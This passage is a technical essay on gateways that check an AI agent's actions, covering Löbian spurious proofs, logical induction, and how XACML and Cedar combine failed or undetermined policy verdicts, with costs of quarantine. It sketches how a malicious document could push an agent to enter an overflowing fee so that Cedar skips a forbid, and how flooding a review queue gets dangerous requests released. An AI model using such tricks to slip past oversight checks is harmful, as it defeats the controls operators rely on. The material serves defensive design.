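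The passenger's arrival time depends on the order of the shuffled sentences. If the accurate sentence (FAST at 1pm, SLOW at 2pm) had come first, the same reasoning would have proved it and the car would have taken the fast road. Some of the nine sentences do not support themselves. For example, a proof of "FAST at 2pm, SLOW at 1pm" would also make the car take SLOW, but the car would arrive at 2pm, so the sentence would be false. A self-supporting sentence must be right about the road the car takes but can be very misleading about the other road.

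Proofs of this kind are known as *spurious proofs*. In the usual example, an agent that could take either $5 or $10 proves that taking the $10 would leave it with nothing, so it takes the $5. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) discusses this and other difficulties for agents that reason about themselves as part of the world. A gateway could make the same mistake if it chose its verdicts by proving what each would lead to. Suppose running a request would do slight damage and holding it would do none. The gateway might prove "if I hold it, the damage is severe, and if I run it, the damage is slight", and therefore run it, causing the slight damage it had proved would result.

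### Does the theorem apply to a search with a limit?

The car example drew two technical objections. In the original version, the car searched for a proof that a sentence was *consistent* with its model of the world. A critic pointed out that a consistent theory of this strength can never prove this, because it would also be proving its own consistency, so the search would always fail. The corrected version, given above, has the car search for a proof of the sentence itself.

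The critic's other objection, a serious one, was that Löb's theorem concerns proofs of any length, while the car stops after a million characters. Let □ₖP mean "T has a proof of P with at most k characters". If P has no proof that short, we can prove in T that □ₖP is false by checking every string of up to k characters. T then proves □ₖP → P, even when P is false. Löb's theorem therefore fails if we simply replace □ with □ₖ.

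Andrew Critch found a version that works, in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). It concerns a family of claims P(k), one for each number k, and a proof-length limit f(k) that grows fast enough compared with the logarithm of k. Suppose T has a single proof that, for every k above some threshold, P(k) is true if it has a proof of at most f(k) characters. Then T proves P(k) for every k above some threshold, possibly a higher one.

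Checking every short string doesn't meet this condition, because each k needs a new and much longer proof. The car's five steps do, because they don't depend on the size of the limit. The logarithm comes from the number of digits needed to write the limit. A limit of a million characters takes only three more digits to write than a limit of a thousand, so a proof about long proofs can itself be quite short.

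Critch's theorem shows that a car will find the spurious proof if its search limit is large enough. It doesn't establish that a million characters is enough, which depends on how the car encodes its map and its program. A designer who relies on a short limit for protection would have to recheck that it is short enough whenever the limit or the encoding changed.

### Stronger theories and single proofs

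One way around the obstacle is to verify the checker using a stronger theory. Call the checker's theory T₀, let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that T₀ proves only truths, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that starts with T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉₉, and after a hundred generations the successors use T₀. A hundred generations may be enough for software that gets a few updates a year. But someone has to choose the starting level in advance, and people have to trust the top theory for reasons that come from outside the whole series of theories.

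Some agents can avoid the loss of strength in favourable conditions. In *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, Soares (2014) proves that certain proof-based agents can approve successors similar to themselves when their environment is a causal graph with a specific structure (a causal graph is a diagram of which events influence which). However, the agent must be able to prove that its environment is well behaved, which is hard for the open internet.

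A designer can also give up general trust and check claims one at a time. The gateway requires a proof for each action before it takes effect. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the method doesn't depend on predicting that future proofs will be correct. However, someone must find a proof for every action, and the gateway has to stay in place for as long as the agent runs.

This scheme makes updates to the agent easier to approve, because the gateway has to verify only that the new version still submits its actions for checking, not that everything it does will be safe. Demski warns in *Understanding Trust* that a desirable property generally doesn't persist by itself, and that every other property the argument for it relies on has to persist too. If the argument for an update assumes that the agent cannot write to the gateway's files, the next update must preserve that restriction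 as well as the submission of actions.

### Breaking the self-fulfilling proof

The simplest fix for the car is to compute an arrival time for each road from the map, as if someone else were going to choose, and then compare the two. The calculation uses no proof about the car's own choice. However, it misses any effect the car's program has on arrival time, for example if the car takes left turns much faster than right turns. The designer can include driving behaviour in the estimate and still leave out the choice of road.

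Another fix keeps the proof search and adds a rule that the car must immediately take any road it proves it will not take. Suppose the car proves C, which contains "if I take FAST, I arrive at 3pm". The map gives "if I take FAST, I arrive at 1pm", so the car can also prove that it will not take FAST. The rule then makes it take FAST, which means it has proved something false. If the car's theory is sound, C therefore has no proof. With a limited search, the car must look for proofs about its own choice with a slightly larger limit, to allow for the extra steps from C to the proof that it will not take FAST.

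Under this rule, if "delete the database" is among a safety system's options and the system proves it will never delete the database, it must delete it. A sound system can therefore never prove that it won't, which is often the guarantee the operator wants. To avoid this, the operator would have to remove every forbidden action from the list of options before the search begins.

The rule also doesn't remove every Löbian trap. Suppose a robot wants to cross a bridge, and a troll who can read its program will blow up the bridge if the robot crosses because of faulty reasoning. If the robot had a proof that crossing leads to an explosion, it would cross only if its reasoning had gone wrong, and the troll would then blow up the bridge. So a proof that crossing leads to an explosion would make that claim true. By Löb's theorem, the robot therefore proves that crossing leads to an explosion and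 doesn't cross, even though it would have been safe to cross for good reasons. People disagree about how to fix this. One proposal is to let the robot consider what would happen if it crossed without treating its own proof as binding inside the hypothetical, but this requires an account of such hypotheticals that ordinary logic doesn't supply.

### Probabilities in place of proofs

Some researchers replace "proved" with a probability. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* presents an approach by Paul Christiano, in which a system assigns a probability Pr to every sentence, including sentences about Pr. The system is allowed to know its own probabilities to any precision short of exactness:

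If a < Pr(φ) < b, then Pr("a < Pr(φ) < b") = 1.

Let L be a sentence that is true exactly when Pr(L), the probability the system assigns to L, is below one half. If Pr(L) were below one half, the system would be certain of that and therefore of L, so Pr(L) would be 1. If Pr(L) were above one half, the system would be certain that L is false, so Pr(L) would be 0. Pr(L) must therefore be exactly one half. The system is then certain that Pr(L) lies between 0.499 and 0.501, or within any narrower bounds around one half, but it is uncertain whether Pr(L) is slightly below one half. This small uncertainty avoids the contradiction. However, the proof shows only that such a Pr exists and gives no program for computing it.

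Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced logical induction in 2016, along with a program that carries it out. The program assigns each sentence a probability every day, as if running a betting market, and revises them so that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited winnings from a limited stake. It learns to give high probabilities to provable claims, often long before it finds the proofs. It also learns to treat its own later probabilities as reliable in most cases, and to give a high probability to the claim that its theory will produce no contradiction within any given computable number of steps. A proof-based agent cannot rely on its own reasoning in this general way.

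These guarantees hold in the long run, with no bound on how long that takes, and the program is far too slow for practical use. A gateway would also need a threshold for running requests. If it runs every request with at least a 99% probability of being safe, even a perfectly calibrated system may be wrong about one in a hundred borderline cases. The operator would give up proofs from sound rules, which have no such error rate.

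### Can an agent simply believe its own logic?

According to another view, there was never an obstacle to overcome, because an agent must always believe without proof that its logic fits the world. Whether proofs lead to truths about the world depends on what their symbols refer to, and a formal system can't establish that by itself. For example, a chess program that lacks the rule for castling can make only valid inferences and still be wrong about the game. The agent's belief in its logic can cover proofs from any source, so agent A can leave the search for proofs to agent B and accept any valid proofs B returns. A can also test this belief against experience and stop using the parts of the logic that give wrong predictions.

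Critics have asked how the belief affects what A does. If A adds it to its logic as an axiom, A gets a stronger logic that can prove the old one reliable but not itself, which recreates the hierarchy of theories. If the belief stays outside A's logic and plays no part in its decisions, A behaves as before and still refuses to build B. Accepting B's proofs also differs from letting B act, because a valid proof that an action is safe does not ensure that B will perform that action and no other.

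Supporters reply that a definition of trust is faulty if it doesn't let a reasonable agent trust itself. The main critic later conceded being too rigid in insisting on a definition that forces the obstacle, and noted that the original paper says only that Löb's theorem naively seems to present one. The disagreement matters less for a gateway, which checks a proof before each action. Its operators have already decided to rely on its logic, so it can use B's proofs without any theorem about its own soundness. Checking each proof is much less help to an AI that has to approve a successor and then leave it unsupervised, because that AI must rely on actions whose proofs it will never see.

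### When acceptance is the only support

The checker should leave a claim undetermined if the only argument for it is that the claim would be true if the checker accepted it. It can test for this by removing every premise that refers to its own verdict on the claim and running the derivation again. If the claim still follows, those premises were unnecessary; otherwise, the argument depended on the checker accepting the claim. For example, an update that comes with a test log, a proof and a note reading "if you accept me, I am safe" should get the same verdict with or without the note.

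Accepting a claim can sometimes make it true by ordinary means. If a gateway runs every accepted program in a container without network access, then "if you accept this program, it will not send data out" is correct because of the container. An engineer can inspect the container, so the operator can write a rule about it without relying on the program's assurance. But the car's proof also came true through the car's own action. Before a designer lets a system act on claims that become true because the system accepts them, somebody should compare the result with what the other choices would have brought.

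### Programs that cooperate because they can prove it

Self-fulfilling proofs are desirable when programs that can read each other's code play the *prisoner's dilemma*. In this game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Critch considers a program called FairBot, which searches for a proof of up to k characters that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds such a proof and defects otherwise.

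Two FairBots cooperate with each other when k is large enough, though it might seem that they would wait for each other and then both defect. If there were a short enough proof that both cooperate, each would find it and cooperate, so the proof would be correct. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, such a proof exists for large enough k. FairBot is also hard to exploit. Against a program that always defects, a sound search finds no proof of cooperation, so FairBot defects too.

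Earlier schemes had programs cooperate only if their code was identical, so renaming a variable was enough to prevent cooperation. FairBot decides based on what it can prove about the other program's behaviour, and two programs written by different people can cooperate if each acts on such proofs. Two companies could in principle exchange files this way, if each company's agent released its file only on proof that the other would do the same. However, a Datalog engine given the rules "release(a) if release(b)" and "release(b) if release(a)" would derive neither release(a) nor release(b).

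## Combining verdicts when some of them are undetermined

Most requests fall under several rules, so a policy engine can sometimes reach a decision even when one rule has no verdict. Suppose a policy refuses any payment that is over the limit or goes to a blocked account, and the list of blocked accounts fails to load. The engine can still refuse a payment over the limit, whatever the list contains. For a payment within the limit, the decision depends on the list. Policy engines handle such gaps differently, which matters most when one rule permits a request and the engine can't evaluate another that might forbid it.

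### Kleene's three values

Stephen Kleene's strong three-valued logic treats an undetermined claim as one that is either true or false, though nobody knows which. When q is undetermined, we evaluate "p and q" once with q true and once with q false. If the two results agree, that is the value of "p and q". Otherwise "p and q" is undetermined too.

| p | q | p and q | p or q |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
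| true | false | false | true |
| true | undetermined | undetermined | true |
| false | false | false | false |
| false | undetermined | false | undetermined |
| undetermined | undetermined | undetermined | undetermined |

"Not" swaps true and false and leaves an undetermined claim undetermined. Kleene also defined weak tables, in which any undetermined part makes the whole statement undetermined. The Kripke-Kleene reading of circular rules uses the strong tables.

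Like the well-founded semantics, the tables don't support reasoning by cases. Suppose one rule permits a request if the customer is in the EU, and another permits it if the customer is not in the EU. One of the rules must apply, but if the customer's location is unknown, both conditions are undetermined, and so is their disjunction.

### Belnap's four values

Nuel Belnap's 1977 logic has four values. It records separately whether there is evidence for a claim and whether there is evidence against it. A claim is *true* if there is only evidence for it, *false* if there is only evidence against it, *both* if there is evidence of each kind, and *neither* if there is no evidence. *The Logic of XACML* (Ramli, Nielson and Nielson, 2011) compares this logic with access-control decisions.

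Kleene's table carries over with "neither" in place of "undetermined", and the new value adds four rows:

| p | q | p and q | p or q |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | true | both | true |
| both | false | false | both |
| both | neither | false | true |
| both | both | both | both |

In the third row, "p and q" is false because there is evidence against it and none for it. Evidence for "p and q" requires evidence for each part, and there is none for q. Evidence against either part counts as evidence against "p and q", and there is some against p. "Not" swaps evidence for and evidence against, so it leaves "neither" and "both" unchanged.

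Belnap's logic also has an operation for pooling reports about the same claim. If one source reports that a document is confidential and another reports that it isn't, the pooled value is "both". If the second source reports nothing, the pooled value is whatever the first source reported.

Missing information and conflicting information need different fixes. If nobody has labelled a document, the gateway can ask its owner. If the owner has labelled it public and the legal department has labelled it confidential, a third opinion won't remove the conflict, so someone has to correct a label or decide whose label takes priority. The risks also differ, because releasing the document in the second case overrides a warning that somebody has recorded.

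### XACML's four decisions

The eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) is a standard for access policies, published by the industry consortium OASIS. In XACML a rule has a condition and an effect, which is either Permit or Deny. Policies group rules and other policies, and each policy names an algorithm for combining their results. There are four possible decisions:

- **Permit** and **Deny** are definite verdicts.
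- **NotApplicable** means that nothing in the policy covers the request.
- **Indeterminate** means that an error prevented a verdict.

NotApplicable is a complete answer, since the engine evaluated the rule and found that it doesn't cover the request. XACML's algorithms therefore ignore such rules if any other rule gives a result. Crampton and Williams, in *On Completeness in Languages for Attribute-Based Access Control*, discuss PTaCL, a research language that instead combines decisions with Kleene's "and" but uses the third value for "not applicable", so a permit combined with an inapplicable policy gives "not applicable". XACML's choice suits large collections of policies better, because most rules don't apply to a given request.

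In the September 2024 draft of version 4.0, OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language* has a MustBePresent setting for each attribute that a rule reads. If the setting is true, a missing attribute causes an error and gives Indeterminate. If it is false, which is the default, the rule receives an empty list of values and evaluation continues. Circular references also give Indeterminate if the engine finds them during evaluation.

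### How two permits produced a denial

In version 2.0, an Indeterminate result didn't show which decisions the failed rule could have returned. *D-Algebra for Composing Access Control Policy Decisions* (Ni, Bertino and Lobo, 2009) gives a counterexample with two policies, each containing a single rule that can only permit. The first rule permits the request, and an error stops the second. A parent policy combines the two with deny-overrides, under which any Deny makes the result Deny.

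Without the error, the second rule would have returned Permit or NotApplicable, and the request would have gone through in either case. But XACML 2.0 returned Deny, even though no rule in the whole policy could deny anything. If both rules had been in the same policy, the result would have been Permit, because the algorithm for combining rules takes into account that the failed rule was a permit rule. The algorithm for combining policies received only "Indeterminate" and treated it as Deny as a precaution.

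*A Formal Language for Specifying Policy Combining Algorithms in Access Control* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2008) traced this and several other problems to the multiple meanings of Indeterminate. It could mean that a permit rule had failed, that a deny rule had failed, or that the engine couldn't tell whether a policy applied. One algorithm also returned it for a conflict, when two policies applied and only one was supposed to. In Belnap's terms, the standard used one word for both missing and conflicting information. The standard also treated failed policies asymmetrically. Deny-overrides turned a failed policy into a Deny, but permit-overrides let a Deny override a failed policy that might have permitted the request.

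OASIS's XACML committee debated the problem by email in 2008. Erik Rissanen, a member, proposed replacing an Indeterminate verdict with Permit, Deny and NotApplicable in turn to see whether the overall decision changes. If it does, the engine should return Indeterminate to report the error to the gateway. Otherwise faults could go unnoticed, or an attacker could manipulate the gateway by interrupting the service that supplies attributes.

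Another member, Rich Levinson, wanted operators to be able to treat an error in a deny rule as a Deny, so that nobody could reverse a refusal by leaving out an attribute. A gateway needs both the visible errors of Rissanen's approach and the cautious decisions of Levinson's, and Rissanen agreed that the standard should offer separate algorithms for them.

Rissanen also passed on a suggestion from Olav Bandmann, a researcher who had analysed XACML formally, to record what the failed rule could have returned. A failed permit rule could never have produced a Deny, so deny-overrides can safely ignore it when another rule permits the request. Rissanen considered the idea too complex to propose at the time, but version 3.0 adopted it.

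### Sets of possible decisions

Ni and colleagues and Li and colleagues suggested similar repairs. In the version by Ni and colleagues, each result is the set of decisions that are still possible. A permit rule that fails gives {Permit, NotApplicable}, and a deny rule that fails gives {Deny, NotApplicable}. If f is the combining algorithm for definite decisions, then two sets X and Y combine into

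F(X, Y) = {f(x, y) : x ∈ X, y ∈ Y}

In the counterexample, X is {Permit} and Y is {Permit, NotApplicable}. Deny-overrides gives Permit for both pairs, so the result is {Permit} regardless of the error. Kleene's tables follow from the same formula if "undetermined" stands for {true, false}. Both treat errors as independent, so neither can settle the example with the two EU rules.

Li and colleagues built a small language, PCL, in which an operator can define new combining algorithms and the engine works out how they treat errors. PCL can express schemes such as "permit only if every policy agrees" but not majority votes, because it has no way to count.

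Ramli and colleagues show that an alternative, modelling Indeterminate as Belnap's "both", gives the wrong result under permit-overrides. Combining Permit with "both" gives "both", which the model then converts to Deny, although XACML returns Permit as soon as any rule permits. "Both" also implies evidence for a denial, which a failed permit rule does not provide.

Ramli and colleagues also object that the sets don't match the XACML standard. When permit-overrides combines a failed permit rule with a Deny, the result is the set {Permit, Deny}, which they read as a conflict. Ni and colleagues define that set as "one of these two, but we don't know which". By that definition the set is correct, and slightly more precise than XACML's result, which doesn't rule out NotApplicable.

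### What version 4.0 keeps

The 4.0 draft keeps the split. Inside the engine, Indeterminate has three forms:

- **Indeterminate{P}:** without the error, the result could have been Permit but not Deny.
- **Indeterminate{D}:** it could have been Deny but not Permit.
- **Indeterminate{DP}:** it could have been either.

A failed permit rule gives the first form, and a failed deny rule gives the second. Deny-overrides then checks the following list in order and returns the result for the first line that fits.

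| Results include | Deny-overrides returns |
|---|---|
| Deny | Deny |
| Indeterminate{DP} | Indeterminate{DP} |
| Indeterminate{D}, together with Permit or Indeterminate{P} | Indeterminate{DP} |
| Indeterminate{D} | Indeterminate{D} |
| Permit | Permit |
| Indeterminate{P} | Indeterminate{P} |
| None of these | NotApplicable |

Permit-overrides is the same list with Permit and Deny exchanged. In the counterexample, the results are Permit and Indeterminate{P}, so deny-overrides now returns Permit.

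*Deny-unless-permit* returns Permit if any result is Permit, and Deny otherwise. It never returns NotApplicable or Indeterminate, so OASIS recommends it for the top level of a policy, where the gateway must have a definite answer. Despite the algorithm's cautious name, a single Permit overrides any number of Denys. If an operator puts permit and deny rules directly under it, the deny rules have no effect.

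The draft also removes one source of confusion by dropping the algorithm that returned Indeterminate for a conflict. Another criticism still applies to the *first-applicable* algorithm, which goes through the rules in order and stops at the first one that applies or fails. If a permit rule fails and the next rule permits the request, the algorithm returns Indeterminate, even though the decision would be Permit whether or not the first rule applied.

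The engine uses the three forms only internally and returns a plain Indeterminate to the gateway. Li and colleagues had complained that this result gives a gateway too little information to respond sensibly. An optional status code helps a little by distinguishing a missing attribute from a syntax error or a processing error. For a missing attribute, the engine may also list the attributes it needs, and the gateway can resubmit the request with their values added. The engine must not list an attribute whose value was already in the request, so the exchange can't go on forever. But the response still doesn't show the gateway whether the failed rule was a permit or a prohibition.

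### Cedar ignores policies that fail

Cedar, the language of the AWS gateway for agents, always returns Allow or Deny. Its policies are permits and forbids, and each one evaluates to true, false or an error. Cedar's documentation gives the procedure:

1. If any forbid is true, the decision is Deny.
2. Otherwise, if any permit is true, the decision is Allow.
3. Otherwise, the decision is Deny.

The engine ignores any policy that fails with an error in each of these steps, a property called *skip-on-error*. It lists the error in the diagnostics it returns with the decision.

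Ignoring a failed permit is safe, because it can only remove a permission. Ignoring a failed forbid can create one. One Cloud Please's *Cedar: Avoiding the cracks* (2023) gives an example with two policies:

- **Permit:** anyone may connect to any endpoint.
- **Forbid:** nobody may connect to the admin endpoint unless viaAdminNetwork is true.

The application sets viaAdminNetwork to true for connections from the admin network and leaves it out for all others. When someone outside that network tries to connect to the admin endpoint, the forbid policy meant to block them tries to read the missing attribute and fails with an error. Cedar ignores the failed policy, so the permit policy applies and the decision is Allow.

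Cedar's designers considered denying every request for which any policy raises an error. They rejected this because an application that works with 100 policies could start refusing all its users when someone adds a faulty 101st. Cedar instead skips any policy that raises an error, and the application can still read the diagnostics and refuse the request itself.

The argument is convincing for permits but weaker for forbids. Cutler and colleagues describe forbids as guardrails that hold whatever other policies permit, but a forbid that is ignored when an attribute is missing doesn't hold. The 101st policy is also less dangerous than it sounds. Cedar first checks whether a request falls within the policy's scope, which names the users, actions and resources it covers, and this check cannot produce an error. An error in the admin forbid could therefore affect only connections to the admin endpoint.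 A faulty policy would block every request only if its scope covered every request.

Redpanda's *Manage Access Policies* describes a platform that has similar permits and forbids but takes an intermediate approach. If a forbid fails, the platform denies the request.

### Three safeguards for Cedar policies

An operator can prevent many errors with a *schema*, which lists the attributes of each kind of user, resource and request, and the type of each attribute. Cedar's validator checks policies against the schema before anyone uses them. If the schema marks viaAdminNetwork as optional, the validator rejects the forbid policy above because that policy reads the attribute without first checking that it is present.

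Cedar's developers proved that validated policies avoid most errors, as long as the requests and data match the schema. According to Cedar's validation guide, a policy can still fail if it refers to a user or resource that the application didn't load, or if a sum is too large for a 64-bit number. In non-strict mode, a malformed IP address or decimal can also cause an error. The engine doesn't check requests against the schema by default, so the application has to do so or use Cedar's optional tools. Policies that passed earlier may start to fail if the schema changes.

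An attacker may be able to cause one of these errors. Strands Agents' *Cedar Authorization* describes a system that checks each of an AI agent's tool calls against Cedar policies, which can refer to the tool's arguments. Suppose a forbid blocks payments when amount plus fee exceeds 10,000. A malicious document could get the agent to enter 9,223,372,036,854,775,807, the largest signed 64-bit integer, as the fee. The addition then overflows, and under skip-on-error the forbid is ignored. If the payment tool reduces excessive fees to a sensible maximum, the payment might go through. Separate limits on the amount and the fee would avoid the addition.

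The next safeguard is to test whether the attribute is present, using Cedar's `has` operator. The admin forbid becomes "unless `context has viaAdminNetwork && context.viaAdminNetwork == true`". If the attribute is missing, the first half is false and Cedar doesn't evaluate the second half. The exception then doesn't apply, so the forbid does, and the decision is Deny.

A presence test has the opposite effect when it is part of the forbid's main condition. Cedar's developers discuss a policy that forbids access when the resource has an owner, the user isn't that owner, and the resource is marked private. If the owner is missing, the condition is false and the policy has no effect. The validator accepts this policy and the diagnostics show no error, so the missing owner results in access being allowed without warning, as a missing field can in Rego. Putting the presence test in the exception,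 as in the admin example, makes the forbid apply whenever the information is missing.

The last safeguard is to refuse the request whenever the diagnostics list an error. This catches a failed forbid whatever the cause, including an overflow or a resource that the application didn't load. But it also refuses requests when the only failed policy is a permit that the request didn't need, which brings back the problem of the 101st policy. An application that records which policies are forbids can refuse only when one of those fails, since the diagnostics identify each policy that failed.

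### One case under every scheme

In the admin example, someone outside the admin network asks to connect to the admin endpoint. The permit rule holds, but the forbid rule fails because the attribute it reads is missing. In XACML, the forbid rule becomes a deny rule with MustBePresent set to true, so it evaluates to Indeterminate{D}.

The table adds two variations for comparison. In one, viaAdminNetwork is present and false, so the forbid applies. In the other, there is no forbid, and a second permit fails because an attribute is missing.

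| Scheme | Permit holds, forbid fails | Permit holds, forbid applies | Permit holds, second permit fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| XACML deny-overrides | Indeterminate | Deny | Permit |
| XACML deny-unless-permit | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| XACML deny-overrides inside deny-unless-permit | Deny | Deny | Permit |
| Cedar as documented | Allow | Deny | Allow |
| Cedar, refusing on any error | Deny | Deny | Deny |
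| Cedar, refusing if a forbid fails | Deny | Deny | Allow |

Deny-overrides combines Permit and Indeterminate{D} into Indeterminate{DP}, following the third line of the algorithm's list, and the engine returns a plain Indeterminate. This is accurate, since the decision would have been Deny if the forbid applied and Permit if it didn't. Whether the connection is allowed now depends on the gateway. Li and colleagues explain that in XACML, one kind of gateway treats Indeterminate as Deny and another treats it as Permit, while the basic kind's response to Indeterminate is undefined.

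Deny-unless-permit allows the connection because one result is Permit, and it would do so even if the forbid rule had returned Deny. Nesting the algorithms solves this. The inner policy applies deny-overrides to the two rules, and the outer policy turns any result other than Permit into Deny.

Cedar as documented allows the connection to the admin endpoint. Refusing on any error blocks that connection, but also blocks the harmless request in the last column. The nested XACML policy and the version of Cedar that refuses when a forbid fails block the connection but allow the harmless request. They still refuse some legitimate requests, because a forbid that fails might not have applied.

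By default, XACML treats a missing attribute as an empty list, so the result depends on how the deny rule is worded. A rule that denies the connection unless some value of viaAdminNetwork is true applies when the list is empty, and deny-overrides returns Deny. A rule that denies the connection when some value of "network" is "external" is NotApplicable when the list is empty, and deny-overrides returns Permit with no sign that anything was missing. An operator who wants the protection of the split therefore has to set MustBePresent to true for every attribute that a deny rule of the second kind uses.

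## Choosing whether to reject, quarantine or leave undetermined

When an XACML engine returns Indeterminate, the gateway still has to allow or refuse the connection. The *verdict* is whether the rules prove a claim, refute it or leave it undetermined. The *response* is what the system does with the input. If the system stores them separately, an operator can change the response without rewriting the rules, and anyone reading the log can tell a request that the rules prohibited from one that the checker couldn't settle.

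Cisco's DefenseClaw gateway treats rejection and quarantine as separate settings. Cisco's *Writing Rego* lists three settings for each severity level a scan can report: whether an agent add-on may run, whether its file goes into quarantine, and whether anyone may install it. An operator can therefore stop an add-on from running but leave its file in place for an engineer to examine.

*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) sets out a theory of when an AI system may rely on a message and act on it. In this theory, an unsettled requirement never justifies accepting an action. Suppose a gateway has a payment's amount but no information on whether the receiving account is blocked. These data fit both a safe payment and a forbidden one. A *sound guard* approves only if every situation that fits the data is acceptable, so it refuses this payment. Alglave and Cousot prove that a guard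 can approve all acceptable cases and no others if and only if situations that look the same always require the same decision. When they don't, rewriting the rules won't help, and the gateway needs another observation, such as a lookup in the list of blocked accounts.

### A default response for each cause

The best response depends on why the proof is missing. The table gives defaults for a gateway that controls actions.

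| Cause | Default response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The text is outside the rules' vocabulary | Leave undetermined and pass to another filter | These rules lack the terms, so more time or more facts won't help |
| The text is ambiguous | Quarantine, and ask the sender to choose a reading | Only the sender knows which was meant; the system should then carry out that reading and no other |
| The premises or rules contradict each other | Reject, and return the contradiction to its author | Waiting won't remove it, and every claim follows from it |
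| The search ran out of time | Reject this version and invite a simpler one | Otherwise senders gain by making requests complicated |
| A fact is missing | Quarantine, and request the fact from whoever keeps the record | One lookup may settle the claim |
| No rule covers the point | Quarantine, and send the case to the policy's owner | Somebody with authority has to decide, and can turn the decision into a rule |
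| The rules form a circle | Quarantine the affected request and send the rules to their authors | The sender did nothing wrong, and a new fact may break the circle |
| The only support for the claim is that the checker would accept it | Refuse it as a ground for permission and decide on the remaining evidence | Any sender can supply such support for any claim |
| The checker crashed or did not answer | Apply the default chosen in advance for that kind of action | A crash is no evidence about the input |

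If the rules contain a contradiction, whoever wrote them caused it, and sending it back to the user only wastes the user's time.

Leaving an input undetermined works better for statements than for actions. A chatbot can show an answer with a note that nobody has verified it, and the reader can take that into account. An action either happens or doesn't, so if the checker returns "neither", the next program's rules determine whether it happens. Holding an action for review can also amount to refusing it, as when a payment is due at five o'clock and the reviewer releases it at six.

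### Comparing the costs

Let p be the probability that an unproved input is dangerous, L the loss if a dangerous one passes, and B the benefit lost if the system refuses a safe one. Let C be the cost of review and delay, and m the share of dangerous inputs that reviewers miss. The expected costs per input are:

- Allow: pL
- Reject: (1 − p)B
- Quarantine: C + pmL

This example uses invented figures of p = 0.02, L = 1,000, B = 5, C = 1.5 and m = 0.05. The expected loss is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 from allowing the input and 0.98 × 5 = 4.9 from rejecting it. Quarantine has the lowest expected loss at 2.5, made up of 1.5 for the review and delay and 0.02 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 1 for missed dangers. In the next table, only p or L changes.

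| p | L | Allow | Reject | Quarantine | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1,000 | 20 | 4.9 | 2.5 | Quarantine |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 | 5.0 | 1.55 | Allow |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 | 4.5 | 6.5 | Reject |
| 0.02 | 50 | 1 | 4.9 | 1.55 | Allow |
| 0.02 | 10,000 | 200 | 4.9 | 11.5 | Reject |

With L at 1,000, allowing has the lowest expected loss when p is below about 0.16%, quarantine when p is between there and about 6.4%, and rejecting when p is higher. With p at 2%, allowing is best when L is below about 79, quarantine when L is between there and about 3,400, and rejecting when L is higher. The most dangerous inputs are rejected without review because reviewers miss some dangers, and once p or L is large enough, those misses alone add more expected loss than refusing every safe input.

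The cost of review, C, also has to be low. With L at 1,000 and B at 5, if C is above about 4.7, quarantine isn't the lowest-cost choice for any value of p. The formula leaves out safe inputs that reviewers wrongly refuse, but these mistakes matter less here. If reviewers refused a tenth of the safe inputs, the cost of quarantine in the original example would rise from 2.5 to about 3.

The hardest figure to obtain is p, because it covers only inputs that the checker failed to settle for a particular reason, and these may be far more dangerous than ordinary traffic. A record of harmless cases is also weak evidence that p is low. If none of n independent cases is dangerous, an operator can conclude with 95% confidence only that p is below about 3/n. Supporting a p below 0.16% would therefore take about 1,900 harmless cases in a row, and even those would be little evidence about what a new attacker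 might send.

The comparison conflicts with Alglave and Cousot's principle because it sometimes favors allowing an action that has not been shown to be acceptable. That is reasonable when the possible loss is small and reversible. If L has no known upper limit, neither does the expected loss from allowing the action, and the sound guard's refusal is the better choice.

### A quarantine that works

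In the two-rule policy, request r1 has no verdict because it has no audit and its rules form a circle. A record for holding it could look like this:

| Field | Entry for r1 |
|---|---|
| Input | The request exactly as submitted, with a fingerprint of its contents |
| Verdict | Undetermined, Monday 10:00, policy version 14 |
| Cause | Circle between "allow" and "hold"; no audit on record |
| Release when | The audit department records audited(r1), and a new evaluation derives allow(r1) |
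| Refuse when | The auditor finds a fault, or Wednesday 10:00 arrives without an audit |

While the system holds an input, it must prevent all of the input's effects, not just the requested action. For example, if a suspicious document stays in a folder that an agent can read, the agent may follow instructions in it. Similarly, an engineer who wants to test a held update has to run it on an isolated machine.

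Some material may already depend on the held input, such as a summary the agent wrote before the hold began. The system should mark that material. FORGE's rules for tracing tainted data can do this if they start from held inputs instead of untrusted ones. The gateway then blocks any external action that carries a mark. When a reviewer releases an input, the checker recomputes the marks, so a summary of two held documents keeps its mark until both are released. If the reviewer rejects the input, the system discards the summary or rewrites it without that source.

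The fingerprint prevents a sender from getting approval for one text and substituting another. In Alglave and Cousot's running example, an agent helps a woman called Oma renew her passport. The agent checks her draft and records that it is ready. Oma then edits a required field, but the agent's context still contains the successful check of the earlier draft. To avoid this mistake, a release should apply only to the contents that the reviewer examined. It should also follow a new evaluation, because other facts may have changed since Monday.

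A hold should have an expiry date, because without one it can turn into a refusal that nobody decided on. When the hold expires, the system should normally refuse the input. If it released the input instead, a sender could get anything through by waiting. The system also needs to re-evaluate the claim when a relevant fact changes. For r1, it can do this when audited(r1) appears. The sender must not be able to write that fact.

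### When the queue overflows

Suppose 12 cases an hour enter quarantine and reviewers working around the clock finish 10. The backlog grows by 2 cases an hour, or 48 a day. After one day, the wait for a new case is 4.8 hours, and after five days it is 24 hours. If holds expire after 24 hours, about one hold in six then expires before anyone reviews the case.

An adversary can cause this deliberately. If ordinary users produce 6 cases an hour, the attacker has to add only a little over 4, for example by submitting ambiguously worded requests. Legitimate requests then wait or expire. Reviewers may also hurry and miss more of the dangerous cases. In the example with p = 0.02 and L = 1,000, quarantine no longer has a lower expected loss than rejection once reviewers miss more than 17% of them. If the operator clears the backlog by releasing the oldest cases, the attacker's harmless requests will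 have caused dangerous ones to be released too.

It is safer to refuse new cases when the queue is full, and to limit how many places one sender can occupy. Attackers with many accounts can get around this limit, so the operator may also need to reserve some reviewer time for established users. Automatic lookups can supply many missing facts before a case reaches a person.

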